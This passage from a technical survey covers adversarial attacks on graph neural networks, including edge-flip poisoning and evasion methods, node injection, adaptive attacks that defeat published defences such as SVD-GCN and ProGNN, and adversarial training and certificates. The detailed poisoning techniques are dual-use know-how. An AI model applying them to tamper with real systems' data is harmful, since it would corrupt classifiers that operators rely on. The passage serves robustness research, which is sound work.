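For example, if an eigenvalue is 0.9 and both nodes have an entry of 0.1 in its eigenvector, linking them raises the eigenvalue by 0.002. If the entries are 0.1 and −0.1, linking them lowers it by 0.038, a change 19 times as large. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues often have positive entries in one cluster of the graph and negative entries in another, so a link between the clusters changes these eigenvalues much more than a link within one.

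The attack converts the new eigenvalues into upper bounds on the singular values and uses them to score each flip. It also drops a logarithm from DeepWalk's matrix, because there was no available method for tracking how the logarithm changes the eigenvalues. Despite these shortcuts, the estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual loss on 20,000 random candidates from Cora-ML. A gradient-based estimate had a correlation of 0.11, which fits the earlier evidence that gradients poorly predict the effect of flipping a whole edge.

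To save more time, the attack scores only a random sample of missing edges and makes all the best flips at once. Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk on each altered graph and used node classification to measure the quality of the vectors. On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges lowered classification performance by more than 23%, though removing edges did little. The effect was smaller on Cora-ML, where removing 6.3% of the edges lowered DeepWalk's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, by about 5% and a GCN's by about 2%.

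*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) also attacks DeepWalk, along with a similar method called LINE, but aims to spoil predictions of missing links.

### Edge flips as probabilities

A greedy attacker never reconsiders a flip. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoided this by adjusting all possible flips together. Their attack gives each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, the probability of flipping the edge between them. During the search, the classifier receives a graph with fractional edges, so the attacker can compute a gradient for every pair and adjust all the numbers slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

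After such a step, the numbers may add up to more than the budget $\Delta$. The attack then projects them back, meaning that it finds the closest set of numbers within the budget. This has a simple solution:

$$s_i=\min\left(1,\max(0,\,a_i-\mu)\right),$$

where $a_i$ is the number after the gradient step and the attack chooses $\mu$ so that the results add up to $\Delta$. If clipping the numbers to the range from 0 to 1 already brings them within the budget, $\mu$ is zero.

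Suppose the budget is two flips and the numbers for four candidates are 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 leaves a total of 2.6, which is over the budget. Subtracting $\mu=0.25$ from each before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to two. The projection makes the candidates compete for the budget, since a number falls if its increase is too small to offset the subtraction.

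At the end, the attack has to convert its final probabilities back into whole edges. It uses them to draw 20 random graphs, discards any that exceed the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest. In the example, a draw flips exactly two edges about 55% of the time, one edge about 23% of the time and three edges about 23% of the time.

This leaves a gap between the fractional graph and any real graph. The toy case used earlier for Nettack shows how large it can be. Adding one whole link from the target to an isolated node that scores +1 gives a surrogate loss of −0.44, which isn't enough to change the prediction. If the attacker instead uses the same budget to add a tenth of a link to each of ten such nodes, the loss is about +0.04. The fractional graph changes the surrogate's prediction, although no single added link can. Sampling can't reproduce this result, because every draw within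 the budget contains at most one added link. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, recommend monitoring this gap whenever an attack uses a relaxation.

In practice, the attack still worked well. Xu and colleagues let the attacker see a trained GCN's weights and change 5% of the edges, and did not retrain the GCN afterwards. Its error on Cora rose from 18.2% to 28.0%. A greedy attack on the same fixed GCN raised the error to 25.2%, which suggests that choosing the flips together helps. Metattack raised it to only 22.7%, but it was at a disadvantage without retraining because its flips are meant to spoil training.

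For poisoning, Xu and colleagues alternated between updating the flips and updating the model's weights. This gave about the same error as Metattack, 30.8% against Metattack's 29.6% on Cora and at best 39.6% against 39.7% on Citeseer. They warn that alternating may itself produce poor weights, which would add to the error.

### A million pairs at a time

Treating every pair of nodes as a variable takes a lot of memory. A citation graph of 169,343 papers has about 14.3 billion pairs, so a single gradient takes 57 GB at four bytes per number. The intermediate results take far more. For example, one copy of PubMed's full adjacency matrix takes 1.6 GB, but an attack needs about 20 GB, according to Geisler and colleagues.

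An attacker who only deletes edges can solve the memory problem by storing just the existing ones. To add edges, the attacker also needs gradients for the missing ones, which make up nearly all node pairs. Geisler and colleagues' attack, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), therefore considers only a small random block of pairs at a time. The gradient for a block of a million pairs takes up 4 MB.

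PR-BCD sets the probability of each pair in the block to zero, takes a gradient step and applies the same projection onto the budget. It then replaces the pairs whose probability is still zero with new random ones. If more than half of the pairs have a positive probability, it replaces the lowest-ranked half of the block instead. This keeps promising flips in the block while the search tries new pairs. After a set number of rounds, PR-BCD stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the remaining probabilities and uses them to sample a discrete graph. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) applies the same search to poisoning and describes sampling several graphs and keeping the best one.

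The search examines only a tiny fraction of the node pairs in a large graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports a run on the 169,343-paper graph with blocks of a million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement, which could have covered at most about 1.4% of all pairs. This can be enough because the attacker only needs to find enough harmful edges, not the most harmful ones. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD did about as well as the full search over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs, block size mattered more, though extra rounds could make up for a small block.

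Their largest global test used a graph of 2.4 million products and around 62 million edges. Changing about 2% of the edges lowered a GNN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a network that doesn't use edges at all. This is strong evidence that GNNs remain fragile on large graphs, but few real attackers could make the more than one million changes that the attack required.

Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes in graphs as large as a citation graph of 111 million papers. They used PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated rounds of neighbour averaging with a single weighted sum. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walker that keeps returning to the target visits each of the other nodes. When an attacker changes the target's links, a short formula updates the target's weights, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the graph. When the attacker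 could change up to a quarter as many links as the target had, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended model.

### Spending the budget near the decision boundary

The choice of loss matters as much as the search method. As with Metattack, an attack that maximizes cross-entropy wastes budget on nodes the model already misclassifies. Geisler and colleagues found this especially harmful on large graphs, where the budget is small compared with the number of nodes. In some runs, the loss rose steadily while accuracy first fell and then returned almost to its original level.

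The table gives the slopes of four losses when there are two classes, to show how strongly each loss pushes on a single node. The margin is the wrong class's pre-softmax score minus the right class's, so the model misclassifies the node when the margin is positive.

| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin −1 | Margin +1 | Margin +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
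| Masked cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh margin | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on images, ignores misclassified nodes but gives all the others equal weight. An attack could therefore waste its budget on nodes that the model classifies confidently, without changing their predicted labels. Masked cross-entropy counts only correctly classified nodes and gives more weight to those near the decision boundary. In a greedy attack on PubMed, it lowered a GCN's accuracy by twice as much as ordinary cross-entropy did.

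Masked cross-entropy hardly helped projected gradient attacks, however. Once a node is misclassified, it stops contributing to the gradient, but the projection keeps lowering the probabilities of the flips that fooled the model. These flips soon become too weak, the model classifies the node correctly again, and the process repeats. The tanh margin loss avoids this:

$$\mathcal{L}=\tanh\Big(\max_{c\neq c^*}z_c-z_{c^*}\Big),$$

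where $z_c$ is the node's score for class $c$ and $c^*$ is its true class. The loss still pushes on a node that has just crossed the boundary, which moves it to a safer distance, and then flattens out so that the attack can spend its budget elsewhere.

### Searching near the target

An attacker who targets a single node can ignore most of the graph. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses this in SGA, the simplified gradient-based attack. SGA extracts the part of the graph within a few links of the target, usually two, adds a set of candidate edges and repeatedly flips the edge with the largest gradient. Its surrogate is the same kind of linear model as Nettack's. When the surrogate is nearly certain of the target's class, the gradients are close to zero, so SGA rescales the surrogate's output to keep them usable.

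Li and colleagues report that SGA ran up to 1,976 times faster than Nettack on PubMed in direct attacks and up to 5,753 times faster in influencer attacks. Searching only a subgraph may make SGA's attacks weaker. Geisler and colleagues gave each target in Cora-ML a budget of half its degree and attacked a GCN without retraining it. SGA fooled the GCN on 51% of the targets and PR-BCD on 65%. Geisler and colleagues suspect that the restriction to a subgraph is partly responsible for the difference, but PR-BCD also used the GCN itself, while SGA relied on its surrogate.

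### Adding nodes instead of rewiring them

All of these searches require an attacker who can change links between existing nodes. On a social network, that would mean taking over other people's accounts, whereas anyone can open a new one. In a citation graph, anyone can add a link to the target by posting a paper that cites it.

Node injection also changes what the attacker searches for. In the toy case, an isolated node linked to the target gets a weight of 0.34, and its score must exceed about 2.3 to flip the prediction. An attacker who can only rewire the graph has to find an existing node with a score that high, while one who injects a node can choose its features to produce such a score, within any limits the data impose.

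NIPA, a 2020 attack, extends RL-S2V's approach to injected nodes. According to *Reinforcement learning on graphs* (2022), NIPA learns which links and labels to give the fake nodes to lower a GNN's accuracy. NIPA is a poisoning attack, but *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* argues for studying injection as evasion. One reason it gives is that a neural network can fit almost any training data, so a defender who has only a poisoned graph may have no way to tell that someone has tampered with it.

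*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies evasion attacks that inject only one node. Its attack, G-NIA, uses a neural network to generate the node's features and links. *GANI* (Fang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) instead aims to reduce accuracy across the whole graph, and generates either binary or continuous features designed to blend in with the existing ones.

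Most of these attacks still depend on a surrogate. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) points out that they can become weaker when the surrogate differs from the target model. Rewiring attacks have the same problem, but it may be worse for injection because the attacker uses the surrogate to choose the new node's features as well as its links.

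### Structural roles and graph transformers

GOttack, which Alom, Ngo and colleagues published in 2025, groups nodes by their orbits, the positions they occupy in small patterns of links. In a chain of three nodes, for example, the two ends share an orbit because swapping them leaves the chain unchanged, while the middle node has its own. GOttack directs a gradient-based search towards candidates from particular groups.

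Ngo and colleagues tested GOttack on a tuned GCN with 50 targets in each of five splits of Cora. With one edge change per target, the GCN misclassified 28.5% of the targets without retraining and 33.3% after retraining. Nettack did about as well, so there is no sign that GOttack has an advantage at that budget. All four of GOttack's developers also worked on the benchmark, so the comparison is unlikely to have been set up to GOttack's disadvantage.

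Gradients are harder to use against graph transformers. These models use attention, which lets a node draw on nodes it isn't linked to, and they get information about the graph's structure from encodings such as the shortest distance between two nodes. Many of these encodings make sense only for whole edges. If an attacker adds a link with a weight of 0.001 between two distant nodes, the distance between them either drops to one or doesn't change, and in both cases the gradient gives no useful information about the edge.

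*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* replaces such components with continuous relaxations, so that gradient-based attacks work on these models too. A relaxation should change smoothly enough to give informative gradients, though it may have kinks, and it shouldn't add much memory or running time. It also has to match the original model on graphs with whole edges; otherwise the attacker would be searching for weaknesses in a different model. The attacker has to design a relaxation for each type of encoding and attention, so a failed attack on a new graph transformer may only mean that the relaxation was poor.

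## Defences and how they fared against attacks built for them

Nettack and Metattack mostly add edges between nodes that have little in common. Many defences exploit this by removing such edges or giving them less weight. Others leave the graph unchanged and try to make the model depend less on any single neighbour. Developers usually tested their defences with edges chosen to fool an undefended GCN, and the defences worked well in those tests. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, by Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, tests seven of the most popular defences against adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, and shows that most of the benefit disappears.

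### Removing edges between dissimilar nodes

Jaccard-GCN cleans the graph before training. For every edge in a citation graph, it computes the Jaccard similarity of the two papers, which is the number of words they share divided by the number that occur in either. If one paper has 20 words, the other has 25 and they share 5, the similarity is 5/40 = 0.125. Jaccard-GCN deletes every edge whose similarity is at or below a threshold and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest. It always deletes links between papers with no words in common, including genuine ones. The method can't work on PolBlogs, because the blogs have no features to compare.

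GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the model. Before each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current representations of linked nodes, removes edges that score below 0.1 and weights the others by similarity. If a paper has three neighbours with similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05, GNNGuard drops the third and weights the other two in a ratio of 2 to 1. An exponential step then narrows this ratio to about 1.4 to 1, and GNNGuard blends the result with the weights from the previous layer. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that GNNGuard uses similarity because attacks concentrate on edges between dissimilar nodes.

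### Approximating the graph or learning a cleaner one

SVD-GCN uses the structure of the graph instead of the features. Its developers observed that Nettack's changes mostly affect the part of the adjacency matrix that belongs to small singular values. SVD-GCN therefore keeps only the $r$ largest singular values and their vectors,

$$A\approx U_r\Sigma_rV_r^\top,$$

and trains a GCN on the result. This low-rank approximation is a dense matrix of fractional links. It preserves broad patterns, such as clusters and nodes with many links, and loses local detail.

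ProGNN learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ while it trains a GCN. It starts with $S=A$ and adjusts the entries of $S$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}+\beta_1\lVert S-A\rVert_F^2+\frac{\beta_2}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\left\lVert\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\rVert^2.$$

The second term of ProGNN's loss keeps the learned graph $S$ close to the observed graph, and the third penalises links between nodes with different features. After each gradient step, ProGNN subtracts a fixed amount from every singular value of $S$ and sets any negative results to zero. If the amount is 0.5, singular values of 3.2, 1.1 and 0.4 become 2.7, 0.6 and 0. It then shrinks the individual entries of $S$ in the same way, which removes weak links. ProGNN assumes that a clean graph is sparse and close to low-rank, and that linked nodes have similar features.

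### Uncertainty, random augmentation and robust averages

RGCN represents each hidden feature of a node as a normal distribution with a mean and variance, where an ordinary GCN uses a single number. It multiplies each mean by $e^{-\gamma v}$, where $v$ is the variance and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma=1$, a feature with variance 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 2 keeps 14%. This protects the model only if fake neighbours increase the variance of the features they affect.

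During training, GRAND makes several copies of the data and sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero in each. It mixes the remaining features along the links several times and passes the result to a small neural network. GRAND penalises the network when its predictions for a copy differ from a sharpened average of the predictions across copies. For example, if the copies average 60% for one class and 40% for another, sharpening with a temperature of 0.5 turns this into 69% and 31%. A network trained this way should rely less on any one neighbour, since that neighbour's features are sometimes missing.

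A single extreme neighbour can shift a GCN's weighted average as far as the attacker likes, but a median is harder to shift. If three real neighbours score −1 and two fake ones score +3, the mean is +0.6, which flips the sign, while the median stays at −1. An exact median gives poor gradients for training, so Soft Median gives each neighbour a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the median. If a distance of 4 multiplies a neighbour's weight by $e^{-4}$, the average in the example is −0.95. The related Soft Medoid replaces the median with the medoid, the neighbour with the smallest total distance to the others.

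Robust averages fail when fake neighbours outnumber real ones. With four fake neighbours in the example, the median would be +3. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a version called Soft-Median-GDC, which also replaces each node's direct links with its 64 strongest connections, as measured by personalised PageRank, so that every average draws on more nodes.

### How the adaptive attacks were built

Researchers working on images had already learned not to trust defences tested only against standard attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues cite two studies, one that easily got past ten methods for detecting adversarial images and another that broke seven of nine defences. They sorted 49 published defences for GNNs by mechanism and found that almost none had been tested against an adaptive attack. Before running any experiments, they picked one defence from each group, usually the most cited, except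 that they took two, Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, from the group of defences that clean the graph without using labels. They left out adversarial training.

The experiments used Citeseer and a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues split each graph's nodes five times into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. For targeted attacks, they chose 120 nodes per split, spread evenly over six groups by degree, and allowed up to twice as many edge changes as the target node had edges. They ran both kinds of attack as evasion and as poisoning.

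Many defences were fragile with their published settings. To avoid understating their robustness, the researchers tuned each one to resist adaptive attacks better without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

The attacker's main obstacle is that a defence often blocks the gradient. GNNGuard's filter, for instance, passes no gradient for an edge it has removed. The attacker can replace or switch off such a component while searching for an attack, as long as the final test uses the complete defence. The table lists the main changes for each defence.

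| Defence | Change to the attack |
|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Consider only edges that the filter would keep |
| GNNGuard | Let gradients pass through the similarity filter, and enlarge a tiny constant that makes them unstable |
| SVD-GCN | Weight each flip by how much of it the approximation preserves |
| ProGNN | Ignore the low-rank penalty, train several copies with different random seeds, and start from flips that worked on a GCN |
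| RGCN | Follow the gradient directly, and enlarge a tiny constant when differentiating through training |
| GRAND | Use one random copy per training step with a fixed seed, and start from flips that worked on ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Compute distances from the median for all nodes, so that missing edges also get a gradient |

A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. The attack on ProGNN needed the most tinkering. At first, edge flips found on one trained copy did damage only if the victim model trained from the same random seed. Switching between copies at random during the search solved this by keeping only flips that harmed many of them.

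### Why the low-rank filter failed

Unmodified Nettack does poorly against SVD-GCN because it uses its budget on edges that SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation of the graph removes. An attacker who knows about the approximation can choose edges that survive it.

An example graph has one survey linked to nine papers, and several separate pairs of linked papers. The survey and its neighbours account for the two largest singular values, both equal to 3, while the pairs have singular values of 1. If SVD-GCN keeps two singular values, it preserves the survey's nine links and drops the links within the pairs. An attacker who targets a paper in one of the pairs gains nothing by linking it to a paper in another pair. The largest singular value among those four papers is only about 1.6, so the approximation drops the new link. If the attacker links the target to the survey instead, the fake link enters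 the approximation with a weight of about 1.10, while the target's one genuine link has a weight of only 0.12.

To find such edges without differentiating through the approximation, Mujkanovic and colleagues took the eigenvectors $v_k$ that SVD-GCN keeps and gave each possible flip a weight,

$$W_{ij}=\tfrac12\left(P_{ii}+P_{jj}\right),\qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_kv_k^\top.$$

$P_{ii}$ is close to 1 if the preserved patterns describe node $i$ well and close to 0 if they describe it poorly. In the example, it is 1 for the survey and 0 for papers in the pairs, so the link from the target to the survey gets a weight of 0.5 and the link to another pair gets 0. The 0.5 is below the true weight of 1.10, but the ranking is right. The attack then treats the approximated graph as the clean approximation plus the flips multiplied by these weights, which gives stable gradients. The attack favours links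 to nodes with many connections. On Cora-ML, a global attack that changed 2% of the edges, about 100, lowered SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

The observation behind SVD-GCN was correct, but Nettack picks the edges that work best against an undefended GCN, in which links to poorly connected nodes carry the most weight. Other edges can also do harm, and an attacker who knows what the filter blocks can switch to them. SVD-GCN's filter also made such attacks more damaging, because it weakened the genuine links that would have competed with the fake ones.

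SVD-GCN's developers had tried an adaptive attack themselves. They took Nettack's flips and replaced the part that the approximation would keep with the corresponding part of the clean graph. Their attack used fractional links that no real attacker could add, yet it harmed SVD-GCN much less than the later attack did, so their test made the defence look more robust than it was.

### Meta-PGD

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues combined Metattack's gradient with the search by Xu and colleagues that treats edge flips as probabilities. In the resulting attack, Meta-PGD, a matrix $P$ holds the proposed changes to the graph as fractions. Each round computes the meta-gradient and updates all the changes together:

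$$P^{(t)}=\Pi_\Delta\left(P^{(t-1)}+\alpha_t\nabla_P\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*(A+P)}(A+P)\right)\right).$$

Here $\theta^*(A+P)$ denotes the weights obtained by training on the altered graph, and $\Pi_\Delta$ is the projection onto the budget. In its last step, the attack samples whole edges, as Xu and colleagues' attack does, but with 100 draws instead of 20.

Unlike Metattack, which cannot undo an edge flip, Meta-PGD can lower the probability of a flip that looked good early in the search but turned out to be useless. It was often stronger than Metattack in these experiments, but it also gets stuck more easily. Starting from no changes sometimes stalled the search, so the researchers often started from flips that had worked on another model. Meta-PGD depended on this against ProGNN and GRAND.

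Among global attacks, the ordinary projected gradient search was the strongest without retraining, and Metattack and Meta-PGD were the strongest with retraining. For single targets, a greedy search that tried every edge flip next to the target or its neighbours usually did the most damage. This search queries the defended model directly, so it adapts to any defence without further work.

### The robustness that remained

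A single budget can flatter one defence over another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised the results over many budgets. For each budget $b$, they took the accuracy $c(b)$ under the strongest attack they had found. They then measured the area between this curve and the accuracy $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ of a network that ignores the links:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\left(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\right)db,$$

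where $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies meet. Beyond that point, the operator would do better to discard the graph, so further losses don't matter. This is the relative area under the curve, which they rescaled so that 0% matches the network without links and 100% means perfect accuracy.

The measure also counts accuracy on the clean graph. Suppose the network without links scores 60%. One model starts at 82% and falls in a straight line to 60% when the attacker changes 8% of the edges. Another starts at 76% and falls in a straight line to 60% when the attacker changes 12%. Their areas before rescaling are 88 and 96, so the second model scores slightly higher despite its lower starting accuracy. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers used the ordinary area under the curve, because almost every target failed within the allowed budget.

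Adaptive attacks reduced the defences' scores by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The comparison attacks were already stronger than those in most studies, because for each budget the researchers used whichever of several global attacks did the most damage to the GCN.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended, tuned GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their developers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median. GNNGuard is vulnerable to deletion because it screens out suspicious links but can't restore genuine ones.

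The targeted attacks used budgets of up to twice the target's degree, which in many cases was enough to change the node's true class, as judged by the Bayes classifier. Some predictions counted as errors at those budgets may therefore be reasonable. This affects the absolute scores more than the comparison with the GCN, which faced the same budgets. The large budgets also can't explain SVD-GCN's collapse under a global attack that changed 2% of the edges.

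These are worst-case results on two small citation graphs. A real attacker rarely knows every detail of the model, so a defence that fails here may still stop some attacks in practice. Keeping the defence secret offers limited protection, because edge flips found on one defence often did serious damage to another, and those found on ProGNN transferred especially well. The adaptive attack was still the strongest in 15 of 16 global comparisons.

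Because the attacks transferred, Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a test for new defences. If accuracy collapses on even one of these graphs, the defence is not robust, and no new attack is needed to show it. Passing proves much less, and they point out that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs made to attack it. They call the collection a unit test, after the quick checks that programmers run before more thorough testing, and argue that developers should still try to break their own defences.

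### Adversarial training and the memorised graph

Adversarial training is one of the few defences for image classifiers that has held up against adaptive attacks. The model trains on inputs that an attacker has just altered to fool it. For graphs, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{A'\in\Phi(A)}\ \sum_{v\ \text{labelled}}\ell\left(f_\theta(A',X)_v,\,c_v\right),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one node. In practice, each training step attacks the current model, computes the loss on the altered graph and updates the weights to reduce it. This is meant to protect against evasion. If someone has already poisoned the training graph, the model learns to keep its predictions stable around the poisoned version, which could make the damage worse.

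Xu and colleagues reported gains from adversarial training in 2019. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argued that these gains were weak evidence of robustness because the tests were transductive, meaning the model had seen every test node and every link of the clean graph before the attack.

Under these conditions, the operator can trivially defend the model by storing the clean graph during training and classifying it in place of any altered graph that arrives. Accuracy under attack then equals accuracy on the clean graph, whatever the attacker's budget. Gosch and colleagues prove that applying this defence to the model with the lowest clean error solves the worst-case problem exactly, when the error is measured on the test nodes. But the resulting model can't respond to real changes in the graph, and if there are never any, the operator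 has no reason to accept an altered copy.

Real models can come close to storing the graph this way. Xu and colleagues combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model predicts the labels of the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on both the known labels and those predictions. In a transductive test, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes and the first model makes its predictions from the clean graph, so the second model learns during training what to predict for each test node. When Gosch and colleagues separated the two methods on Cora, self-training accounted for most of the robustness. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust.

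They then tested an extreme case of this flaw by training GPRGNN, a more flexible model, against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contained. Its accuracy on the test nodes hardly fell even under severe attacks, because it had learned to ignore the edges and had memorised which guessed label went with which set of words.

### Adversarial training with unseen test nodes

In an inductive test, the test nodes aren't in the training graph, so the model can't memorise the answers. Gosch and colleagues held back 10% of the nodes on most graphs, trained on the rest, then added the held-back nodes and attacked them. Self-training is harmless here because it doesn't assign guessed labels to test nodes.

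They also argued that a GCN is too rigid to benefit much from adversarial training, because it has a fixed rule for mixing neighbours. GPRGNN learns how much to draw on nodes at each distance:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\hat{A}^kH\right).$$

$H$ holds scores that a small network computes from each node's own features. The coefficient $\gamma_0$ sets the weight of those scores, $\gamma_1$ sets their weight after one round of mixing, and so on up to ten rounds. Training adjusts the coefficients along with the network's weights, so the model can rely less on the distances where an attacker does the most harm.

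The attacker used during training also matters, because a model trained against one with only a global budget can learn to disregard links. In a demonstration on a small social network, GPRGNN trained this way almost ignored the graph. Gosch and colleagues therefore extended PR-BCD to also limit the changes at each node, usually to half its degree. The resulting attack, LR-BCD, considers candidate flips in order of strength and accepts one only if the global budget and the limits at both ends still allow it. For example, if a paper with four links has already received two changes, the attack skips any further flip that touches it.

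The table gives accuracy (%) on Citeseer for models that were not retrained after the attack. The budget is 25% of half the test nodes' total degree, so if their degrees sum to 400, the attacker can change up to 50 edges. Adversarially trained models were trained against LR-BCD unless the table lists another attack.

| Model | Clean | Attacked by LR-BCD | Attacked by PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
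| GCN, adversarial training | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Soft Median | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training with PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

Under the LR-BCD attack, adversarial training adds about 11 percentage points to the GCN's accuracy, and switching from the GCN to GPRGNN adds 5.5. Doing both adds nearly 25, so the more flexible GPRGNN seems to benefit much more from the training. The attack lowers the adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy by less than four points, compared with almost 27 for the ordinary GCN. On the clean graph, the trained GPRGNN is no less accurate than the GCN.

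The gains on other graphs were also large. On Cora-ML, with the same relative budget, LR-BCD left the ordinary GCN with 48.5% accuracy and the defended GPRGNN with 74.4%. On Squirrel, a heterophilic graph, the figures were 15.8% and 33.8%. Before the attack, however, the defended model was less accurate on Squirrel than the GCN, at 37.8% against 42.0%. On the citation graph of 169,343 papers, adversarial training used less than 20 GB of memory and doubled the number of changes needed to push GPRGNN's accuracy below that of a neural network that ignores links. The defended models also had higher certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions that are proven robust.

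Unlike most earlier defences, these models faced attacks that used their own gradients, so the Citeseer results are considerably stronger evidence than the original tests of SVD-GCN or ProGNN. However, the attacks used for training and testing are closely related, and each did less damage to the GPRGNN trained against it than to the one trained against the other attack. The averages also come from only three random splits. A different kind of search, such as the greedy one that tries every flip, might find weaknesses that block searches miss.

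Adversarial training has since spread to applications. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports substantial gains from using it on a GNN that detects attacks in network traffic. The tests added traffic from compromised machines to randomly chosen machines.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Some of the newest defences come with adaptive tests and others don't, and it can be hard to tell which from the name of the attack alone. *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, tests its method, PerturbEmbedding, with random edges, Metattack and PGD, the projected gradient attack. PGD is adaptive if the attacker runs it on the defended model, and non-adaptive if the attacker runs it on an ordinary GCN and applies the resulting edge flips to the defended model's graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that "PGD",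 when mentioned in a defence paper without further explanation, almost always refers to the non-adaptive version.

Filtering edges remains popular. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) estimates how well each edge resists perturbation and prunes the graph accordingly. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that attacks add links between dissimilar nodes in homophilic graphs and between similar nodes in heterophilic ones. Their defence, *GJDNet*, compares neighbours in several learned feature spaces and filters out those whose similarity is extreme for that neighbourhood. It also draws a sphere around each class and leaves unclassified any node that falls outside all of them.

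Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet on eight graphs with Nettack, random changes and Min-Max, the alternating attack by Xu and colleagues. They report no attack adapted to GJDNet itself. With 25% of Cora's edges changed, GJDNet classified 77.7% of nodes correctly and a GCN 73.9%. More than half of that lead was already present on the clean graph, where GJDNet scored 85.6% and the GCN 83.3%. On PubMed, with the same share of edges changed, an older method that rebuilds links from feature similarity scored 77.1% and GJDNet 68.0%.

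The same experiments show how much a non-adaptive test can miss. Under Min-Max, SVD-GCN kept 81.8% accuracy on Cora with 5% of the edges changed, about the same as the GCN. Judging by its numbers of nodes, edges and features, this is the same graph on which the adaptive attack had brought SVD-GCN below 24% by changing 2% of the edges. GJDNet may be much more robust than SVD-GCN, but these tests can't show whether it is. An obvious adaptive attack on GJDNet would choose fake neighbours whose similarity is typical of the target's neighbourhood, so that the filter keeps them.

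*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive evaluation. The method leaves the fake edges in place and adds new nodes, with labels and links, to outweigh them. A diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, learns to produce these nodes from the attacked graph. While the model trains, a learned mask drops suspicious edges and a penalty favours low-rank representations, so that it doesn't copy the attack. The operator then trains an ordinary or already defended GNN on the enlarged graph.

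Part of the effect is dilution, since adding 785 synthetic edges to Citeseer lowers the fake edges from 25% to 20.6% of the normalising edge count without removing any of them. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a simple linear classifier that uses the generator's representations, but they say it gives no guarantee for the GNN trained afterwards. Adding the synthetic nodes to SG-GSR, a strong existing defence, produced consistent but modest gains.

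## Proofs that a prediction cannot be changed

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because a better attack may succeed, as one did against SVD-GCN. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction.

Such a proof is about the worst-case margin. For a target $t$ with predicted class $c_t$ and some other class $c$, this is

$$m_t(c)=\min_{(A',X')\in\Phi}\left(z_{t,c_t}(A',X')-z_{t,c}(A',X')\right),$$

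where $z$ is the model's score for a class and $\Phi$ is the set of permitted altered graphs. If $m_t(c)$ is positive for every other class, the prediction can't change. An attack computes the margin on one altered graph, so it shows only that the minimum is at most that value. A certificate needs a number that the minimum can't fall below. If this lower bound is positive, the prediction is safe. Nodes for which the bound is negative but no attack works remain undecided.

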